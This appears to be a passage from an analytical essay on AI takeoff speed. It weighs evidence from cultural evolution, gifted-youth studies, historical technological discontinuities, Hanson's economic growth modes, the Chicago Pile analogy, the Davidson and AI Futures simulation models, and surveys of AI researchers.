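Much of the human advantage may come from what people learn from each other, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He gives the example of the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died of malnutrition in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but didn't know how to prepare it safely. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that no one person could have worked out in time. Hanson also attributes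 much of humanity's success to culture.

The timing supports culture as the explanation for the most recent human progress. People went from stone tools to nuclear reactors with brains of about the same size, so better hardware can't explain that change. Culture is a less complete explanation of how people came to differ from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also learn from each other, but they accumulate far less knowledge, and something about human brains must account for the difference.

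AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that the brain's visual system also needs visual input to develop well, but that doesn't mean its design comes from the surroundings. Human children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. Feral children therefore show that culture is necessary for human intelligence, but not how much of that intelligence it supplies.

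If culture explains most of the gain, a forecaster shouldn't expect one clever machine working alone to advance rapidly. An AI trained on humanity's writing also starts with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to build up, so it can't get the same boost again. But culture also depends on how well its members pass on what they know, which people do slowly, through speech, writing and years of school. AI systems that could share skills by copying files might accumulate knowledge much faster, so the cultural explanation is compatible with a fast takeoff by a large population of AI systems.

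### What experts and gifted people show

Sotala uses research on living people to ask how easily AI could become more capable than humans, and by how much. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will achieve a goal.

Experts mostly do this by recognizing patterns. In one case that Sotala takes from the psychologist Gary Klein, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because a kitchen fire didn't behave like the others he knew. It was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. He couldn't explain his decision at the time. The floor collapsed just after they left, and the main fire turned out to be in a basement he didn't know about.

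People need good feedback to develop this kind of skill. A 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau lists weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges among the professions whose experts perform well, and psychiatrists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those whose experts perform badly. Weather forecasters face similar problems every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out.

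An AI would also need feedback, but Sotala thinks it could sometimes get it without waiting for real-world results. Chess players improve by studying old games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and checking the answer. An AI could do the same with many records at once, including recordings of conversations. He thinks mathematics and software security would need little contact with the outside world, but physics would probably need new experiments.

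Sotala's evidence on prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest about world events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Sotala reasons that if modest differences between people have such an effect, an AI that tracked many more causes might predict much better still. People can mentally simulate about three causal factors at a time, whereas computer models can include thousands. But he thinks the superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else, so their success doesn't show how much thousands more would help.

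To find out whether extra ability stops helping at the top of the human range, he uses the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed over 5,000 exceptionally talented people for decades. The figures below compare the lowest and highest quarters of the top 1% in ability.

| Outcome | General population | Lowest quarter of the top 1% | Highest quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
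| Earned a doctorate | About 1% | 20% | 32% |
| Got tenure at a top-50 US university | Not reported | 0.4% | 3% |
| Earned a patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% |

In a group selected for ability at a level of one in 10,000, 19% had earned patents. So greater ability went with more achievement even among very able people. The tenure figures are harder to interpret because universities have a limited number of posts, and more able candidates wouldn't create more of them. Patents are a better guide, but they don't show whether more able people can design minds more able than their own, which is the evidence a takeoff forecast needs.

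Sotala adds that human intelligence faces limits that AI wouldn't share, including the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy use and the speed of nerve signals. He sees no reason why the benefits of intelligence should end exactly at these biological limits. This is a good argument that AI could surpass people, but it doesn't show by how much. On speed, he concludes only that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world abilities in a relatively short time.

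### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet doubts that improving a mind can accomplish much by itself. He argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and other people. A human brain in an octopus's body, he suggests, might not survive for long. He points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain proportionally more power over their circumstances, and he concludes that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do.

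The study of gifted youth partly supports him. Only 3% of people in the highest quarter of the top 1% got tenure at a top-50 university. But they were about seven times as likely to get it as those in the lowest quarter, so ability did matter.

Yudkowsky replies that the human range is too narrow to support Chollet's conclusion. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and he couldn't have had a complex new mental ability that everyone else lacked. Suppose such an ability needs ten genes, each present in half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would inherit all ten, which is too few for selection to build up the ability efficiently. Complex mental machinery is therefore nearly the same in everyone, so comparing people can't show what a different design would do.

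Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI reply that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, and this didn't stop humans from becoming much more capable. He agrees that any mind needs some experience to learn a new task, but argues that it may not need much. An AI might, for example, learn to control an octopus's body in three days. Chollet's argument shows that an AI needs experience, tools and data to improve, but he would have to measure how much of each it needs to show that these requirements would make takeoff slow.

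### Is scientific progress linear?

Chollet's main historical evidence is science. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, so he thinks science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI. He calls its progress "measurably linear". In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, mathematics isn't advancing significantly faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a steady rate for decades. He thinks bottlenecks cancel out the benefits of better tools. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

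"Measurably" is too strong, at least for physics and mathematics, because neither field has an agreed unit of progress. Chollet's comparison of the two half-centuries is a judgement.

The same straight line on a graph of progress can also have different implications for takeoff, depending on what its units measure. Suppose a field's knowledge stands at 100 points and rises by 10 points a decade, while research effort doubles every decade. If the points measure ability directly, ability takes ten decades and ten doublings of effort to double, so r is 0.1. If ability doubles with every 10 points, it doubles once per doubling of effort, so r is 1.

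The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) disputes that scientific progress has been linear. In *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, he argues that it has been accelerating because scientists turn its results into tools. Computer simulations help physicists, for instance, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He doesn't offer measurements either. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, though he gives little evidence for this, and doesn't expect a single unified AI to have that problem.

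Chollet also claims that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice, which is easier to test. Yudkowsky's counterexample is world economic output. Computer chips are another, since engineers use computers to design better ones. In the figures that Thorstad cites, the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about 25 times in 50 years. So a system with this kind of feedback can grow exponentially for decades, though the feedback alone might not have sustained that growth, because companies also spent far more on chip research over that period.

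Even if science as a whole does advance linearly, the comparison leaves out the feedback that matters most for AI, which is that the researchers themselves would become more intelligent during an intelligence explosion. Physicists in 2000 had better instruments than physicists in 1900, but their brains were no better.

### What people cannot show

Developers can copy a trained AI system, with everything it has learned, as many times as their computers allow. People can't be copied, so raising and educating someone to match a top physicist takes about thirty years and may not succeed.

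No one can speed up a person's thinking, either. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that they might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for experiments. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.57 in the growth equation. With the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for Stockfish, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 15 times faster. Either would still be an enormous change, and no research group has ever worked that fast.

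People can't edit their own design. Yudkowsky notes that they have no documented source code and no way to make a second version of themselves to experiment on. A developer can save an AI system, change one part, test the result and restore the saved version if the change fails. Evolution also tested changes, but each round took a generation.

These differences mostly favour a faster takeoff than human history would suggest, though copying may help less than it seems. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. AI systems could exchange information much faster, but identical copies might also make identical mistakes. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were more accurate in teams, where they could pursue different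 angles and share what they found. But every human team consists of different people, so these results can't show how much a thousand copies of an AI system would achieve together.

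## Evidence from past technologies and economic growth

Humans have built many technologies, so forecasters can count how often technological progress has jumped. They can't do this with the step from chimpanzees to humans, because evolution has produced only one species that builds advanced technology.

### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for technologies that had improved abruptly, to help estimate how likely AI is to do the same. The researchers asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions, of which around fifty remain unexamined or unfinished, according to the project's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers analysed 38 trends in about 21 areas, including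 ship sizes, bridge spans and superconductors.

They measured a jump by how many years ahead of the old trend the progress arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of 5, so the jump is worth 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation.

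The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of the ten events that caused those 14.

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
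| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
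| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Whether a technology's progress counts as a sudden jump often depends on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than other explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper source of explosive power.

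How far ahead of its time a technology appears depends on which curve the researcher expects the old trend to follow. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been rising along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

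The study's most quoted figure, that 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump, is too high for technology in general. The researchers describe their sample as heavily skewed toward jumps, because they were looking for them, and the figure as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, gives a lower estimate from a different list of 50 technologies. Twelve seemed to have big jumps, and the post's author assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%.

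A trend in the AI Impacts sample had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or roughly 1% per decade. But such jumps made up 14% of all the progress in an average trend, because each one is so large. To estimate whether AI will jump in the 2030s, a forecaster should start from roughly the 1% figure. If they assume that AI will go far beyond human level and want to know whether it will get there in a jump, they should start from roughly 14%. Neither figure fits a takeoff forecast exactly, and selection effects make both too high.

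These measures show little evidence of jumps in AI. The best chess programs made no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, although the earlier trend covered only two years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from a low probability of a jump in any particular technology. It calls the arguments that AGI is an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

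A fast takeoff doesn't require a jump. If each doubling of AI ability took 13% less time than the last, progress would accelerate smoothly. Changes in the rate of progress may therefore matter more than jumps. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa2Cu3O7 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. She calls the link between jumps and rate changes a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterward.

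### Whether weaker versions come first

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect slightly weaker AI systems to come before the most powerful ones. Their disagreement about these precursors is partly about impact. Christiano thinks they would transform the world almost as much as the most powerful systems, and Yudkowsky doesn't.

One of his reasons is that similar technologies can perform very differently. He says AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in Go. Another is that a technology's effects can depend on thresholds in the outside world. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes almost no difference if approval and manufacturing take up the rest of the time. He also challenges readers to name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value, or a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth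 as many transactions.

Yudkowsky chose Amazon and Bitcoin because they stand out, so they are weak evidence, and the same kind of selection makes AI Impacts' 32% too high. Both also compete in markets where the leader tends to take most of the customers, so a small lead in technology can become an enormous lead in value. That might happen with AI companies too, but a jump in one company's market share would not necessarily mean a jump in what AI can do.

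The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic fits both views. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so it was about six years ahead of ships in speed. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplanes didn't affect the record until 1919, when one had the range to cross and did so about four times as fast as the best liner. Weaker aeroplanes had existed for 16 years by then, as Christiano would expect, but anyone watching only the record for crossing the Atlantic would have seen no sign of them, as Yudkowsky would expect.

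Someone who also followed the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming. Grace makes the same point about missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to reach about 7,000 knots early on, far faster than any 1950s aeroplane. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and a forecaster could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons once rockets could fly that far. For AI, this suggests tracking the abilities that a takeoff would require, such as doing research without help, as well as AI's effects on the economy.

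The study also gives some support to Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are trying to improve. AI Impacts separated measures of product features, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to the product's purpose, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six trends closer to performance had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, and Grace still lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people work harder on them.

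### Hanson's growth modes

Economic growth combines the effects of all technologies, so a single invention rarely has a visible effect on it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) argued that only a few changes have permanently altered how fast the economy grows. He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called modes. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode, but noted that brain size isn't directly comparable with output.

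| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 150-fold |

Hanson then asked how quickly the world economy would double if another growth mode began and sped up growth by a similar factor. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing that by the 144-fold change from farming to industry gives 16 days, and dividing it by the 246-fold change from hunting to farming gives a little over 9, so the economy would double every week or two.

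He estimated when the next growth mode would begin from how many times output doubled in each earlier mode. It doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. It had already doubled more than nine times under industry, which would make the next mode overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would begin around 2072.

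Hanson's explanation is that a new way of producing things may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argues that the most likely cause of another transition is machines that can do most human mental work, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories could produce these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. He adds that this forecast doesn't depend on how quickly the machines get smarter. So even if Hanson is right about very fast economic growth, his growth modes don't show whether AI would go far beyond human level.

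The two-week figure also depends on an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which nobody has observed. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His model gives a shorter time because it treats the transition to industry as unfinished, with growth still speeding up. Measured growth has slowed instead. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post by Christiano, lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0, which took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. If industry's real doubling time is 15 years, the transition from farming to industry made growth 60 times faster, and another speedup of that size would bring the doubling time down to three months.

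Hanson's later range seems to mix the two figures. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he starts from an economy that doubles every 15 years, speeds it up by a factor of 60 to 250, and gets a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

Three months would still be astonishing, so the larger problem is the number of cases. The world economy has been through only two such transitions, and two similar numbers can easily be a coincidence. Hanson's method can be tested on the last transition. A forecaster in 1700 who knew only the earlier speed-ups of 152 and 246 would have predicted that the doubling time would fall from farming's 909 years to between 3.7 and 6 years. It actually fell to 15 to 20 years. The prediction is surprisingly close, but this is one test, and the 152 comes from the growth of brains rather than the economy.

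Hanson ran a different check, fitting his preferred model only to data up to 1900. This fit gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but put the midpoint of the transition at 2060 instead of 2020. It also predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. The industrial transition was well under way by 1900, so this check doesn't test whether anyone could predict a transition before it starts. In the abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

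### Curves that reach infinity

Other writers describe continuous acceleration rather than the few abrupt changes Hanson sees. Potapov (2018), in *Technological Singularity*, describes history as a series of transitions to new levels of control, from simple reflexes to learned associations, thought and culture. He proposes that capacities grow exponentially between transitions and that the time to the next transition shrinks geometrically, so infinitely many transitions would fit into a finite time, as in a speed explosion.

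Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted such a curve to a list of milestones running from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. He measured the rate of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years until the next. The best-fitting curve, 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones per year in year t, matched the list almost perfectly. It gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29, one per century in the early 1800s, and an infinite rate in 2029. A second list, which the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently, gave an infinite rate in 2027.

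Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change slows down, and he doesn't expect anything infinite to happen. He and Potapov therefore draw nearly opposite conclusions from similar curves. The formula is already hard to take literally, because for 2026 it implies a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution about every year and a half.

The choice of milestones could produce this curve without any acceleration in history. In Korotayev's formula, the gap after each milestone is about 49% of the time left until 2029, so each milestone is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. People tend to divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. A historian who picked one event from four billion years ago, one from two billion, one from one billion, and so on down to the last few decades would get the same formula. Someone who did this in the year 1000 would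 have found a curve that reached infinity around that time. Panov's independent list doesn't rule this out, because he was also looking back from around the year 2000.

World output doesn't have this problem, since nobody has to decide which events count, but the figures for most of history are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel examined the claim that growth has sped up in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began, and found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, a standard set of estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The data were at least as consistent with a single speed-up around the Industrial Revolution. Hanson's hunting mode has a similar weakness, because his figures before 10,000 BC consist of two population estimates.

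Christiano agreed that the ancient figures are unreliable, but replied that they therefore also can't count against continuous acceleration, and that the reliable figures, from after 1500, show growth speeding up over several centuries. He also objected that Hanson's model has more parameters to adjust because it uses three separate modes, so it should fit better even if it's wrong.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, David Roodman wrote that output can reach infinity in a finite time even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with output. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power B, any B above zero is enough, and Roodman estimated B at about 0.55. But his own statistical model of long-run growth, fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a 10% chance of output as high as it was in 1820, so he was open to the idea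 that growth accelerates in bursts.

Even the best output data can't show which of these patterns will hold once machines do the research. Open Philanthropy argues in a report on explosive growth that 120 years of steady growth isn't enough to rule out another acceleration, given how much growth has sped up in the past. That is a reasonable case for keeping the possibility open, but it doesn't make an AI takeoff likely. Extending a growth curve can also mislead. The hyperbola for British warships pointed to infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

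Growth figures may also be a poor way to watch for takeoff. Hanson expects a new growth mode to exist on a small scale well before it changes total growth. In Christiano's similar scenario for AI, an automated part of the economy might double every year or two, adding about five percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of output, and ten points one or two years later. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep world output near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to get around them, so output figures would give no warning if he is right.

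### The Chicago pile

In 1942 Fermi's team predicted a runaway process before anyone had seen one, and they could track its approach with their instruments. A reactor runs away once k, the number of new neutrons produced per neutron, passes 1, but the team based their forecast on how the reactor behaves while k is still below 1.

Uranium gives off a few neutrons by itself. Suppose one of them enters a pile with a k of 0.9. On average it leads to 0.9 new neutrons, those lead to 0.81, those to 0.73, and so on. The sum 1 + k + k² + k³ + ... equals 1/(1 − k), so one original neutron produces a total of 10, counting itself. With a k of 0.99 the total is 100. Physicists call this subcritical multiplication. The neutrons would die out if the uranium stopped giving off new ones by itself, but the level of activity shows how close the pile is to a runaway reaction.

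The total rises more and more steeply, so it is hard to extend by eye. Its reciprocal, 1 − k, falls in a straight line as k rises and reaches zero when the reaction becomes self-sustaining. In this invented example, each new layer raises k by 0.01.

| Layers | k | Total neutrons per original neutron | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
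| 49 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1.00 | No limit | 0 |

A physicist who stopped at layer 40 would have seen the reciprocal of the neutron total fall from 0.20 to 0.10 over the previous ten layers, and could have predicted that it would reach zero at layer 50. Extending the total itself in a straight line, from 5 to 10, would have given only 15 at that layer.

In a real pile, each layer also changes the overall size and shape, so Fermi used a slightly different quantity. According to the encyclopedia entry *Chicago Pile 1*, he divided the square of the pile's radius by the intensity of its radioactivity. The team installed a neutron counter at the 15th layer and took a reading at the end of every shift, about every two layers. During construction they found they could leave out twenty of the planned layers. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project,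 Smyth describes how they kept the reaction shut down with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to check how close the pile was to a self-sustaining reaction. Any one strip was enough to stop the reaction.

The pile's builders also had a lot of practice. *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy* counts the final pile as the 31st experimental one. According to the eyewitness account *The First Atomic File*, the first uranium experiments to measure k took place in July 1941, more than a year before the pile ran. Impurities in the uranium and graphite absorb neutrons, so theory couldn't supply the value of k, and nobody knew whether it could be pushed above 1 with the materials they could get. They had to measure it in smaller piles of similar materials.

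Neutron counts from the earlier piles qualify Yudkowsky's point that an almost-working reactor came only an hour before the working one. Those piles produced hardly any power, so their effects gave no warning, but physicists could tell from the counts that a working reactor was getting closer.

### What AI forecasters have instead

Fermi's forecast needed a law that held on both sides of the threshold, a quantity he could measure before reaching it, and test assemblies made of the same materials as the final pile. AI forecasters have something resembling each.

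Forecasters can use the growth equation to predict takeoff. In it, progress accelerates if r is above 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows if k is above 1. But r could change as ideas run out or experiments become the bottleneck, whereas neutrons behave the same way in a reactor's 57th layer as in its 30th. Physicists had also tested their theory of neutrons in many other experiments. Economists have fitted the growth equation to research done by people, and nobody has checked whether it still holds when AI systems do all the research.

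The equivalent of a neutron count would be a measurement of how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next one. Estimates exist, such as Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the feedback they observed with the feedback that self-sustaining progress would need. But a single estimate isn't enough to find the threshold. Fermi needed several readings that fell along a line, and he knew how many layers he was adding to the pile between them. An AI forecaster would need repeated measurements on the same scale and some way to tell how much closer each new system is to full automation.

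Even a good series of readings would forecast only part of a takeoff. Fermi could use the straight line to predict where the reaction would become self-sustaining, but not how fast it would grow, which depended on the delayed neutrons, or how far it could go before something stopped it.

Equivalents of Fermi's test assemblies are harder to find for AI. Chess and Go programs are a poor match because getting better at a game doesn't make them better at AI research. A language model that helps its developers build the next model is a closer match because it is already part of the process that might run away. Fermi could also stop the reaction after every reading by putting the cadmium back. An AI developer who measures a stronger feedback loop each year has usually released the system by then, and competitors are building their own.

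## Simulation models and expert judgement

Fermi's team could predict the threshold because their readings fell along a straight line. AI forecasters have no such line, so some of them build computer models from rough estimates of everything that seems to matter. The modeller writes equations that link quantities such as research effort and software efficiency, and gives each uncertain quantity a range. The computer picks a value from every range, calculates one possible future, and repeats this thousands of times. If 2,000 out of 10,000 futures contain a takeoff shorter than a year, the model's probability of such a takeoff is 20%.

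Running the model more times makes the 20% more precise but doesn't improve the input ranges. If a modeller guessed most of those ranges, the result is mostly a guess too, although the calculation does show which guesses matter.

### Davidson's two models

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) was the first detailed simulation of this kind. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Chip performance, algorithms and spending on chips had measurable trends, but he largely had to guess how much computing power it would take to train AI that could do every task, and how much less would be enough for 20% of them. His very rough estimate was that full automation would take ten thousand times as much. His median estimate for takeoff was about three years, with about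 a one-in-four chance that it would take less than one.

The size of that gap strongly affects how long it takes to cross. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a tenfold gap takes one year to cross, a ten-thousandfold gap takes four and a hundred-millionfold gap takes eight. AI that helps with the research shortens all of these times. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, because no AI system was at either end of it.

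Davidson and Houlden's 2025 simulation for Forethought, a research institute, covers a narrower period. It begins when AI systems have fully automated AI research and estimates how much progress would come from better software alone. They guessed that automation would initially speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, the returns to research, and assumed that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. They concluded that a software explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but was unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten years into one.

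Of those three inputs, only r is based on measurements, and they come from narrow systems. It also has the largest effect on speed. In a simplified version of the model without limits, where efficiency used to double every eight months and AI researchers don't get in each other's way, a thousandfold gain takes about six months with an initial speed-up of 8 and an r of 1.2. Varying only the speed-up from 2 to 32 changes that time from two years to seven weeks, while varying only r from 0.4 to 3.6 changes it from about 1,500 years to ten weeks.

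### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known forecast from a simulation, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published it. He and his co-authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

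One part of the underlying model extrapolated the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In many of the model's runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The modellers argued that the doublings have to speed up eventually, because an AI that could do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon.

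In 2025 a pseudonymous writer published a long critique of the model, including this accelerating curve. One problem is that the date it gives depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly on how capable AI is now. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the target is a task that takes a person a month. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes gets there in about 28 months. An AI with a horizon of one second, 900 times shorter, needs only 11 months more. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the second AI would need almost four years more than the first.

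Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, disagreed with the critic about method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes to the write-up. In December 2025 the group published a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

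### The AI Futures Model in August 2026

The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. The first version dated this milestone by extrapolating time horizons, which made the date very sensitive to how quickly the horizon's growth was assumed to accelerate. In a February 2026 note, copied by Longterm Wiki, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa found that changing this assumption could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His own simpler model, as METR summarizes it, gave 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

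Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue and coding uplift as two other ways to place the milestone. Revenue is easy to measure, and it had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they had to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

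Their simplest uplift model has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's values for them show how it works:

1. AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, so the gain over working without AI is 1.
2. The gain doubles every 5 months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which is a gain of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Raising the target from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Current uplift matters much more, and measurements of it differ. Anthropic's employees reported about 4x in an April 2026 survey, which would move the date to around September 2027. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A value of 1.04x would move the date to spring 2030. The 5-month doubling time is also partly a judgement. The surveys suggested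 about 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened this to 5 out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The full model has more parts. Each forecaster sets its inputs, weighs the three methods and adjusts the result by hand. In August 2026, the forecasters' final dates for the Automated Coder were far apart.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
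| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates mark the beginning of takeoff. To forecast its speed, the model continues through later milestones up to superintelligence. The August version added the time needed to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Halstead then made two reasonable corrections to the results, based on his own judgement rather than the simulation. In some runs he capped the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at ten, five or two years, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production. In a quarter of runs he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unforeseen delays.

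### What AI researchers think of the argument

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. They asked some respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that once AI does almost all research and development, better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI", and that within less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster".

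Other questions were about what would happen after high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
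| Explosive technological progress 2 years later | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years later | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years later | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years later | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

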